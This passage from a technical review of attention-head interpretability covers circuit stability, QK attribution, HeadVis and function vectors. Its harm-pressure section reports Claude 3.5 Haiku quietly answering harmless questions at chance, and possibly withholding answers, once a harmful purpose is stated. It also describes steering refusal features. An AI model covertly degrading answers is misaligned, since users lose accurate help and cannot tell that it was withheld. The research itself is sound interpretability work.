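Circuits also change with the data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They resampled the prompts 100 times and repeated the whole search each time. They used EAP and its variants on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter Llama models. They also reworded prompts, varied the noise used for corruption, and changed settings such as whether to combine scores by mean or median.

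To compare two circuits, they divide the number of edges in both by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Two 100-edge circuits that share 60 edges have an overlap of 0.43, because 60 of their 140 distinct edges are shared. The circuits varied substantially under nearly every kind of change. Fast approximations caused only part of this variation. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of patching each edge on the name task in GPT-2 small, the effects still differed widely between prompts. Approximation added noise, and choosing a cut-off turned small differences in score into different sets of edges.

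Two circuits can share their strongest edges and still have a low overlap, because many edges may have scores close to the cut-off. A low overlap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the important heads change. An overlap weighted by each edge's effect would be more informative for someone trying to explain a particular head.

Even unlimited data may not pick out one circuit. Méloux and colleagues argued in an earlier 2025 paper that several incompatible explanations can satisfy the usual criteria equally well. Having more than one circuit is harmless if two routes run in parallel, because each is a faithful circuit alone and a complete account includes both. It is a problem when two accounts give the same components different jobs. On ordinary name prompts, for example, "copy the name that appears once" and "avoid the position of the repeated name" always give the same answer, so a circuit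 that matches the model's answers could support either. To decide between them, researchers need an intervention or a new kind of prompt for which the two predictions differ.

### Replies to these problems

One reply is that different edges can do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted circuits separately from different groups of inputs. Circuits found with ACDC, EAP or EAP-IG had no consistent advantage on the group they came from, so their differences didn't seem to reflect different ways of doing the task. If that is common, low overlap reflects the search more than the model, though it still undermines any claim that depends on a particular edge.

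Statistical tools address part of the uncertainty. In 2024, Shi and colleagues proposed formal hypothesis tests for whether a given circuit is faithful. Méloux and colleagues point out that these tests take the circuit as fixed, so they can't show whether another sample of prompts would have produced a different one. They therefore recommend routinely resampling the data and reporting how much the circuits vary. The success of the shared-task entry that discarded edges with inconsistent signs suggests that resampling can also improve a circuit.

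Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests the proposed roles directly. A researcher states what information each component passes on, then replaces the component's output with its output on another prompt that should carry the same information. If the account is right, the model's behaviour should persist when all these replacements are made at once. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on a small scale. When they changed the names but kept the position of the repeated one, patching the repetition-detecting heads had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, compared with at least 88% when they changed the position. This is good evidence that the repetition-detecting heads pass on a position and not a name.

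The full test treats every path from input to output separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which Miller and colleagues say often makes the test impractical. Passing it also doesn't prove that an account is the right one. An account in which every detail of every activation matters will pass, because it permits no real replacements. A pass is therefore informative only if the account specifies what a head ignores.

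Researchers could apply a limited version to the detection heads that Chu and colleagues found. If those heads pass on only that a request is harmful, the model should still refuse a request about a bomb when researchers replace the heads' output with their output from a request about poison. If it refuses less often, and swapping outputs between two poison requests has no such effect despite changing them by as much, the heads also pass on something about the topic.

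## Explaining why a head attends where it does

Path patching can show that an earlier head causes the toy refusal head to attend to "poison", but not whether the earlier head's output represents the word itself, the user's intent, or something else about the request. QK attribution splits an attention score into contributions from features, so researchers can label each contribution and test it separately.

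### Features and attribution graphs

The individual numbers in a residual stream vector rarely mean anything clear. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection:

$$x = \sum_f a_f v_f + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $v_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, $a_f$ is its activation, $b$ is a constant bias, and $\varepsilon$ is the error, the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Most activations are zero on any one token. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, so a name such as "harm detection" is an interpretation and can be wrong.

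An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt contribute to one another and to the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew such graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a network with 30 million features to stand in for the model's MLP layers. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph runs from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to the answer "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

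These graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, which makes each connection a linear contribution but leaves out why the heads attended where they did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". A graph with fixed attention patterns correctly shows a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction of "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model read from that word and not another. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Kamath and colleagues say that for many prompts the missing explanation of attention made the graphs useless.

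### Splitting an attention score

The attention score from section one is bilinear, which means that it is linear in the vector at each position when the other vector stays the same. Writing $W_{QK}$ for $W_Q^\top W_K$, the score is

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$$

Kamath and colleagues replace both vectors with their features, biases and errors, then multiply out:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_f \sum_g a_f a_g \left(v_f^\top W_{QK}\, v_g\right) + \sum_f a_f \left(v_f^\top W_{QK}\, b\right) + \sum_g a_g \left(b^\top W_{QK}\, v_g\right) + b^\top W_{QK}\, b + \text{error terms}$$

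Here $f$ runs over features at the query position $i$ and $g$ over features at the key position $j$. Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one pair of features, and the terms add up to the score. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the same expansion and separates each pair's contribution into the two activations, which depend on the prompt, and the part in brackets, which depends only on the model's weights.

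A query feature combined with the key-side bias adds the same amount to the score of every source position, so it cancels in the softmax and has no effect on attention. A key feature combined with the query-side bias raises a position's attention score whatever the query contains.

Suppose the toy head's score of 2 at "poison" breaks down as follows.

| Query feature (activation) | Key feature (activation) | Weight between them | Contribution |
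|---|---|---|---|
| "about to answer" (2) | "intent to harm" (3) | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| "about to answer" (2) | "the word *poison*" (4) | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Bias and error terms | | | 0.1 |

On a question about treating a poison ivy rash, the "intent to harm" feature should be inactive. The score for "poison" would then fall to 0.5, and if the other two tokens still score 0, its attention weight would fall from 0.79 to 0.45. If the first two contributions were swapped, the score would fall only to 1.6 and the weight to 0.71. The breakdown therefore gives a prediction that distinguishes a head that responds to the word *poison* from one that responds to a request to harm someone.

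In a real model, 100 active features at each position would give 10,000 pairs, so researchers sort the pairs by size and read the largest. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions in the text, so a token's position affects the score even though the residual stream doesn't contain that position. Kamath and colleagues say that the method can handle this with some changes.

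### Finding the heads that matter for an answer

A score's breakdown is only useful for heads that carry something the answer depends on. Kamath and colleagues find these heads with head loadings, which divide an edge in the attribution graph among the heads that transmit it. For a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

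$$\text{loading}_h = a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\right) A^h_{ij}$$

The part in brackets measures how strongly the head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature, and $A^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight.

The formula covers only one layer. Information can travel between features several layers apart through chains of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by training an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so each edge crosses one layer and at most one head at a time. But with this method, contributions through MLP layers are no longer linear, and a graph may describe only the exact prompt it came from.

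On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried "Sally" to the end of the text. Two feature matches raised these heads' attention scores, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from only these heads' keys made the model stop repeating "Sally" and predict generic names for aunts instead. An earlier group of heads had moved the information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". In the standard account of induction, such heads simply attend to the previous token, but here their scores came mainly from a match between "first name" and "title preceding name" features.

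Even these descriptions simplify what a head responds to. In a version of the prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", the model correctly followed the second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". A query feature for "Mary" matched a key feature for "token after Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles matched each other. The two matches contributed to the head's attention largely independently, so no single pair of features explains it.

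Kamath and colleagues had to change the features in roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads at once. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, a difference they attribute to self-repair. Their explanation therefore applies to a group of heads with similar inputs and doesn't establish that any one of them is essential.

Asked in French to complete "The opposite of 'small' is", Haiku answers "grand". Kamath and colleagues found that "opposite" features on the query side raised the scores of the heads that turn "small" into "large". Suppressing those features made the model suggest synonyms of "small" instead. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) independently reports a similar match between a head's query features and what it does in another model, where a small set of heads converts "large" into "small".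 The features that activate one such head's query respond to large quantities and to words indicating opposition or contrast.

### Choosing an answer from a list

Multiple-choice questions show what QK attribution adds to an attribution graph. When Haiku was asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, the original graph, without QK attribution, had an edge from the "B" in the question to the "B" in the answer but did not show why Haiku chose B.

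Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic traced this edge to a fairly small group of heads, which they call answer selection heads. A "correct answer" feature was active on the key side, on the tokens of option B, and the query side had a feature that was active when the model needed to answer a multiple-choice question. Together, these two features raised the attention score. The "correct answer" feature also raised it in combination with the query-side bias, so the heads always tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the model has to pick one.

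To test the proposed mechanism, Kamath and colleagues changed the "correct answer" feature only in the heads' keys. They suppressed it over option B, and in two further versions also injected it over option A or option C. They report that the resulting changes in the model's answer supported the mechanism. The experiment is convincing evidence of how the heads choose between options because it changes the feature they are supposed to respond to while keeping the option's text the same.

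It explains less about how the model identifies the date. The "correct answer" feature seemed to draw on features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) adds that the head's OV circuit copies the option's label to the output, and that the head appears to have a broader function on ordinary text.

### Concordance and discordance heads

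In the multiple-choice case, different key features explain why a head prefers one option. In another case, Kamath and colleagues found that nearly the same information produced opposite answers because different heads carried it. They asked Haiku to answer yes or no to whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. They found no clear evidence of the mechanism they had expected, in which the model works out the colour of a banana and compares it with the colour in the question.

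Kamath and colleagues traced "Yes" back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and "No" back to one for discordant statements. Both features received strong inputs from the word "banana", mostly from general noun features, and the differences between those inputs didn't explain the different answers. But one set of heads, which they call concordance heads, carried the information in the yellow case, and another set, which they call discordance heads, carried it in the red case.

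QK attribution explained which set of heads became active. The query came from the colour and the key from "banana". The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, while "red" and "banana" did the reverse. A concordance head attends when the two fit and writes a signal that the property is plausible, while a discordance head attends when they don't fit and writes a signal that the statement is discordant.

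Kamath and colleagues then suppressed one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature in the heads' queries on the yellow prompt. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of even one of these heads could flip the answer. Concordance heads had to be scaled up more to change "No" to "Yes" than discordance heads did to change "Yes" to "No". The researchers suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, whereas one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

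The same heads responded as expected to sums. On "18+5=23", a feature for numbers five apart interacted with the "5" to raise the concordance heads' scores, and the effect reversed when a 6 replaced the 5. Again there was no clear sign that the model calculated the total first. The heads' weights provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the autoencoder's features. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ were mostly positive for concordance heads, as they would be for a matrix that gives similar inputs high scores, and mostly negative for discordance heads. No one yet knows how many kinds of agreement these heads can check.

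### Harm pressure

Later in 2025, Purvi Goel and three colleagues used these methods to study a safety-relevant failure. In their preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 multiple-choice questions, each with two options. When the researchers put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, the model answered 62 (48.1%) correctly. They call this effect harm pressure.

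In a made-up example, a user asks, "I want to kill my neighbour's roses. Which would do it, (A) compost or (B) salt?" and the model picks A instead of declining to answer. A list of refusal phrases would miss this behaviour, and the probability of an opening such as "I cannot" might also show very little.

An accuracy of 48.1% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. If the model had consistently chosen the wrong option to mislead the user, its accuracy should have been close to zero, as it was for the Llama model that Campbell and colleagues instructed to lie. The overall accuracy fits better with something disrupting the model's choice, although a model that deliberately withholds the answer to about half of the questions could also produce it.

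Anthropic's researchers tested three explanations.

If the harmful statement changes which answer the model treats as true, the "correct answer" feature should move to the wrong option. With the harmful statement present, the feature's total activation over the right answer's tokens fell, but it was still higher than the total over the wrong answer's tokens on 93% of questions. This is evidence that the model still represented the right answer as correct for most questions, but it doesn't show how important that representation was to the model's output. The remaining 7%, or about nine questions, may have a different explanation.

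When the model answered wrongly, the answer selection heads often attended more to the wrong option than to the right one. This is strong evidence that the main cause was not a later component, such as a late MLP layer, reversing a correct selection. If it were, the heads should still have attended more to the right option.

QK attribution supported the explanation that refusal features interfere with the heads' attention. The usual match between "correct answer" keys and "need a multiple-choice answer" queries still raised the heads' scores, but features related to harm and refusal now lowered them. The two options received similar amounts of attention, and the wrong one often received slightly more.

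### The refuse-and-redirect feature

One query-side feature had especially strong negative interactions. The researchers named it "refuse and redirect" because, across a broad collection of text, it was active where the model detected harm in a request and offered an alternative. The weights didn't support the obvious guess that this feature lowers attention to anything marked as correct.

To judge the size of an interaction, the researchers calculated the interactions of 1,000 random pairs of features in a standard answer selection head. They then expressed the interaction of each pair of interest in standard deviations from the mean of the random pairs.

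| Key feature | Query feature | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Need a multiple-choice answer | Strongly positive |
| Harm detection | Refuse and redirect | 3.4 standard deviations below average |
| Correct answer | Refuse and redirect | Negligible |

The refuse-and-redirect feature therefore shifts the heads' attention away from content that the model has marked as harmful. The correct answer to a question with a harmful purpose is often harmful, so it receives less attention. In the made-up question, the heads would attend less to "salt" because it would kill the roses, not because it is correct.

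Some invented scores show how this could change the choice.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct answer" × "need an answer" | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| "Harm detection" × "refuse and redirect" | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| Score | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Share of attention between the two | 43% | 57% |

Without the second row, the right answer would get 82% of the attention. The positive match is just as strong when that row is included, but the negative match outweighs it. The explanation therefore doesn't need a component that computes the right answer and then outputs the other one.

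### Steering the two sides

The researchers tested this account by steering, which means increasing or reducing a feature's activation while the model runs.

| Change to the model | Accuracy with the harmful statement |
|---|---|
| None | 48.1% |
| Reduce "refuse and redirect" | 93% |
| Reduce it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads | 93% |
| Reduce "harm detection" over the right answer | No consistent recovery |
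| Increase "harm detection" over the wrong answer | 81% |

The result for the middle-layer heads is the best evidence in the study. Reducing a refusal feature throughout the model could change the answer in many ways, for example by acting directly on the output. Reducing it only in the heads' queries leaves most of those routes unchanged, yet accuracy recovered just as much, and the answer selection heads went back to attending mostly to the right answer. This didn't change the keys, so the weaker "correct answer" activation under harm pressure can't be enough to cause most of the errors.

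The recovery may be partly artificial if reducing the feature pushes its activation below zero, as Lindsey and colleagues did in their own experiments. If "refuse and redirect" becomes negative, its product with "harm detection" changes sign, and the heads attend more to harmful content. In the invented scores, reversing the feature would turn −2.0 into +2.0, and the model would answer correctly partly because the right option looks harmful. Setting the feature to exactly zero would avoid this. Researchers could also test for the problem with questions whose wrong option is the more harmful one, where extra attention to harmful content should reduce accuracy.

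The mirror-image intervention, reducing "harm detection" over the right answer, didn't consistently restore that answer, and this needs more explanation. The interaction is a product, so removing either side should remove it, and this intervention should have worked about as well as reducing "refuse and redirect".

One reason could be that the model represents harm with many features. Let $r$ be the refuse-and-redirect feature, and let $g$ run over all the key features that signal harm. Their combined contribution at position $j$ is

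$$a_r \sum_g a_g\, w_{rg}$$

where $w_{rg}$ is the weight between the two features. Setting $a_r$ to zero removes the whole sum, while setting one $a_g$ to zero removes a single term. If ten harm features each contribute −0.2 at the right answer, suppressing one of them raises its score only from 0 to 0.2, and the wrong answer still leads with 0.3. Increasing one harm feature over the wrong answer can work because a researcher can turn it up until that option's score falls far enough.

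Anthropic's researchers similarly suggest that the model may combine assessments of harm across many layers. They had to steer "harm detection" in earlier and more layers than "refuse and redirect". They also found that the error terms interact with "refuse and redirect" in ways they hadn't worked out. So the query side of the account has good causal support, but "harm detection" describes only part of what the heads respond to on the key side.

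The name of a feature is also a poor guide to whether steering it will work. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel and two colleagues describe two features that both respond to the colour green. Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red. Suppressing the other had no effect on that question, but it changed the model's answer when it had to give the code for green used in web pages. They then gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to pick the one in each group that would change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activated each feature. Adding the words that each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355. The "harm detection" feature in the failed intervention might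 likewise detect harm without contributing much to these particular attention scores.

### Measuring what the features leave out

A way to explain scores without an autoencoder would help show how much its errors matter. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do this by comparing keys that match a query in one respect with keys that don't. For queries $q$ and keys $k$, they calculate

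$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q k^\top \mid \text{match}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\right]$$

If the keys are otherwise the same on average, the difference isolates the part of the interaction that depends on the match. Singular value decomposition then gives the query and key directions involved.

Lee and colleagues applied this to heads in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B that attend to list items in a requested category, such as fruits. They needed only one direction for each of five categories. When they swapped the components of two items' keys along these five directions, for example between a fruit and an animal, much of the attention moved from one item to the other. Far less moved when they used five random directions. Some attention stayed where it was even with the category directions, so the head was also using something else.

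Other heads find which box contains an object. Their scores depended on both the object's identity and its position in the list, and swapping both kinds of information moved most of the attention. Lee and colleagues then split a head's scores into a part due to order, a part due to identity, and an unexplained remainder. The remainder shows how incomplete the explanation is for each token.

The same approach could test the harm-pressure account in an open model. A researcher could compare keys from harmful and harmless options while the model answers questions with a harmful purpose, then remove the directions that distinguish them. If the "harm detection" feature failed because it was one of many, removing the whole set of directions should restore the right answers. The researcher has to know which difference to look for, but QK attribution has already suggested one here.

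### Competition between positions

QK attribution explains a head's attention scores, but the head's behaviour depends on how those scores compare across positions. If refusal features lowered the scores of both options by 2, the balance between them would not change, although the head might attend to some other token. A large negative contribution at the right answer therefore matters only if it is larger than the contribution elsewhere.

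The harm-pressure study partly addresses this problem by comparing the right and wrong options directly, which is possible because there are only two plausible places to attend. In a long request, any of hundreds of tokens could draw attention away, and Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find the important competitors. The problem remained in May 2026, when Luger and colleagues wrote that they had studied only one pair of positions at a time. A head might follow a rule such as "attend to the harmful phrase if there is one, and otherwise to the question" by giving harmful phrases higher scores, and studying one pair of positions wouldn't reveal that rule.

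*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) accounts for competition between positions by explaining the attention weight after the softmax. Its method, ACC++, uses singular value decomposition to split a head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys. A candidate signal is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions. ACC++ estimates how much each signal contributes to the attention weight, so a signal that raises every position's score equally gets an estimate of zero. It then removes the strongest signals one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold.

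This produces much smaller circuits than an earlier version of the method, which used an approximation based on scores before the softmax and defined signals less precisely. On the name task in Gemma-2 2B, the average circuit shrank from 7,086 connections to 215. ACC++ also needs no autoencoder or contrasting prompts. But its signals come unlabeled, so Franco and colleagues had a language model describe them from the texts in which they were strongest. Another model judged whether each description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this test, 63% of signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. The test is easy to pass, because even a vague description can fit the chosen texts better than random ones.

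For harm pressure, ACC++ could show whether the refusal signal helps determine the final attention weight, including its effect on tokens outside the two options. ACC++ would give stronger evidence about competition than QK attribution, but its signals would be harder to interpret.

### How far the account extends

Anthropic presents the harm-pressure findings as preliminary. They come from one small model and one artificial format. For that format, they support a specific account of how refusal features disrupt a group of heads, including what the heads normally attend to and why a harmful statement changes this. They don't show that the same interaction produces ordinary refusals, in which the model declines to answer at all.

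There are signs that "refuse and redirect" also affects other kinds of withholding. The researchers looked for more key features that interact negatively with it in the answer selection heads. They found one for users listing medical symptoms, when the model typically declines to diagnose and recommends seeing a doctor. They saw a similar pattern when a user asked for help with a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a legitimate one. These examples have less causal support than the multiple-choice results, since the 93% recovery applies only to the 129 multiple-choice questions.

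Before Anthropic trained it as an assistant, the base model answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements. Assistant training must therefore have contributed to the effect, but it may not have changed the heads. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model seemed to have formed general "harmful request" features during fine-tuning by combining more specific concepts from its earlier training. Training might similarly have made "refuse and redirect" active at the position where the model answers, while the heads' QK weights already turned attention away from harmful content when that feature was present. This is plausible because Zhou and colleagues found that Llama 2 still refused with its base model's attention weights. Researchers could test this explanation by putting the QK weights from Haiku's base model into the assistant version. If harm pressure persisted, the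 cause would lie mainly in the heads' inputs.

Only Anthropic can run that test on Haiku, but researchers elsewhere can look for similar interactions in open models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, built with tools from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. The graphs replace the model's attention layers with more interpretable units and list the query-key feature pairs that make each unit attend to a position. Before using them for this question, a researcher would have to establish that Qwen3-1.7B gives wrong answers under harm pressure.

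## Whether a head keeps its role in other contexts

The account of harm pressure comes from multiple-choice questions. Very little of the text a model reads is multiple choice, so the answer selection heads must do something else most of the time. The same is true of any head that researchers found with a narrow set of prompts, including the safety heads in Llama 2. The role they found could be one of several unrelated functions, or a special case of a broader one.

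### Heads on ordinary text

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues at Anthropic released HeadVis, a tool that displays what a head attends to across a large sample of text and breaks the head's scores and outputs down into features. They used it to study several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

One induction head matched rhymes. When a line of verse ended in "gleam", the head attended to the line break after an earlier line ending in "dream" and promoted another line break. Its QK circuit matched the vowel sound instead of the token, while its OV circuit copied as usual. The standard description of an induction head needs only a small change to cover this head.

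Earlier work found that another head, in an early layer, helps Haiku keep track of line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attends from the second part of a split word to the first, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". It does the same within years such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776". To check whether these behaviours were separate, Luger and colleagues ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, on the head's queries, keys and outputs. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in each case. Such plots can mislead, but together with the clear attention patterns they make it likely that the head has three unrelated roles.

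Even the head's role with years was narrower than expected. The feature breakdown suggested that it covered every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor QK attribution had revealed this cut-off.

The answer selection head has a broader role than selecting multiple-choice answers. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions, and it was also active when Haiku had to label the sentiment of a sentence and in a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, its OV circuit copied something from the attended token, and its QK circuit matched a feature for "relevant content" with a feature for being about to produce that content. The features were different each time and nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key weights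 mapped the "relevant content" features close together. This is decent evidence that the head has one general role, finding whatever the model is about to mention. Luger and colleagues favour that reading but aren't fully convinced, because "attends to relevant content" rules out very little and they have no description precise enough to test against every example.

They had a more specific hypothesis for a head that attends to the odd one out. They wrote 185 sentences, each saying that five cities are in one country when one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. The head's query and key weights explain this. A country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17 in the residual stream, but −0.47 after the weights are applied, while the similarity for cities elsewhere is then close to zero. The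 head therefore attends away from matches, much like the discordance heads.

On ordinary text the rule was much harder to see. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied Zambian features to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as the rule predicts. With the other 51 African countries, the median attention was 0.27, so the rule predicts the direction of the change but doesn't explain why attention from "Ivory Coast" was so high. Other examples had no odd one out, or weren't about places at all. The 98% result is good evidence that the head can follow the rule, but little evidence of how much of its behavior the rule explains.

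Researchers outside Anthropic can now make the same check on open models. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that Neuronpedia, a site for exploring model internals, had added HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

### Several roles in one head, and one role in several heads

A head with several unrelated functions is called polysemantic. If the toy refusal head also joined the pieces of split words, removing it would weaken the danger signal and make long words harder for the model to process, and either change could reduce refusals. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* makes this objection to single-head ablation, citing a head in a four-layer model that Janiak and colleagues found in 2023 to have several functions. The review also says that heads seem to become more polysemantic as models grow, though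 other evidence, discussed below, suggests the opposite.

It is hard to say how common polysemantic heads are, because it depends on how one counts jobs. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attended while the model read passages from four novels. Oskin sorted the attention into twelve categories, such as the previous token or an earlier occurrence of the current one, and set aside attention to default tokens. The median head's largest category held only 23% of the remaining attention, and just one head came close to using a single category. But when Oskin merged the twelve categories into four, 191 heads came close to using only one. The categories mostly describe position and repetition, so if a head has one job defined by meaning, as the answer selection head may, its attention would be spread across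 several of them.

The reverse problem is a role spread over several heads, which researchers call attention superposition. For example, one head might write "danger" plus "greeting" and another "danger" minus "greeting". Their sum is a clean danger signal, but each head alone seems to mix two signals, and removing either leaves a stray greeting signal. Luger and colleagues suspect that this happens in real models but know of no confirmed example in a large language model.

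Even a head with one job can be hard to describe, because heads have high rank. Rank is the number of independent directions a matrix uses. If $a_r$ and $b_r$ are the rows of the query and key matrices, the attention score is

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{r=1}^{d} (a_r\cdot x_i)(b_r\cdot x_j)$$

where $d$ is often 64 or 128. The score can therefore combine 128 different comparisons between two positions, and the head's output can vary along 128 directions. An MLP neuron writes along only one direction, so if it has two jobs, later layers need other neurons to tell which one it is doing. A head can write the results of two jobs along different directions, and later layers can separate them without help. Polysemantic heads therefore don't require superposition.

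A high-rank head can still be simple to describe. A head that can copy any token needs many directions, but "copies the token it attends to" describes it well. A head is difficult to describe when its directions neither separate into distinct jobs nor follow a short rule. Luger and colleagues think the answer selection head may be one of these.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) looks for better units than the model's own heads. It trains a replacement for an attention layer. The replacement has thousands of heads, each of which writes along a single direction, and only a few are active at once. It had cleaner versions of induction heads and, in Llama-3.1-8B, a family of heads for particular arithmetic operations. Luger and colleagues object that single-direction outputs split a job such as copying into many pieces, although the job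 might be easier to understand as a whole.

### Function vectors

Some of what heads write does work in other contexts. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, by Todd, Li and colleagues, studied prompts that demonstrate a task with examples, such as "hot: cold, big: small", and then give a new word. Todd and colleagues recorded each head's average output at the end of such prompts. They then scrambled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and patched in one head's average output at a time. The heads that did most to restore the right answer, averaged over many tasks, form a set $\mathcal{A}$. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs:

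$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{h}^{\,t}$$

In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the set contained 10 of the 448 heads. Adding the vector to the residual stream at the last position, about a third of the way through the network, made the model perform the task. Accuracies are averages over six tasks, on words the model could handle when given ten proper examples.

| Model | Prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
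|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Scrambled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-J | No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Scrambled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | No examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After the phrase "The word 'x', means", GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 1.5% of the time without the vector for opposites and 55.2% of the time with it. The vector did more than promote a list of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues replaced it with a substitute that promoted the same top 100 words, accuracy on opposites in prompts without examples fell from 48.2% to 4.8%.

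This is much better evidence of a portable role than ablation can provide, but it applies to a group of heads and to an average over many prompts. The method also works better in some models than in others. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors from newer models, but the vectors didn't make Gemma 3 models perform tasks without examples.

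The vectors also carry information about the format of the examples. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. They also built "concept vectors" from heads whose outputs were similar for prompts involving the same concept, whatever the format. They then gave Llama 3.1 70B the word "salty" after a mix of examples showing opposites and French translations, and tried to steer it towards the English opposite. The table gives the token whose probability rose most and the increase in percentage points.

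| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French examples | "su", which begins the French word *sucré*, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice examples | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

Concept vectors carried over better across formats but generally had smaller effects when the formats matched. The two kinds of vector also came from mostly different heads. In four models, the top 20 heads for causal effect and the top 20 for stability across formats had between zero and four heads in common. If refusal works similarly, the heads that represent harm most consistently may not be the ones that contribute most to refusals.

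### Induction heads and learning from examples

Function vectors changed how researchers see the role of induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had proposed that induction heads drive most in-context learning, even in large models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt tested this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they took the top 2% of heads by induction score, which measures attention on repeated random tokens, and the top 2% by Todd and colleagues' causal score.

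The induction heads and function vector heads did not overlap at all in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the rest. But the function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads also had high causal scores. Removing induction heads could therefore also remove heads that carry function vectors. To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed either induction heads outside the top 2% for function vectors or function vector heads outside the top 2% for induction. In models with over a billion parameters, removing these induction heads hurt accuracy on tasks with ten examples about as little as removing random heads. Removing these function vector heads still hurt it badly.

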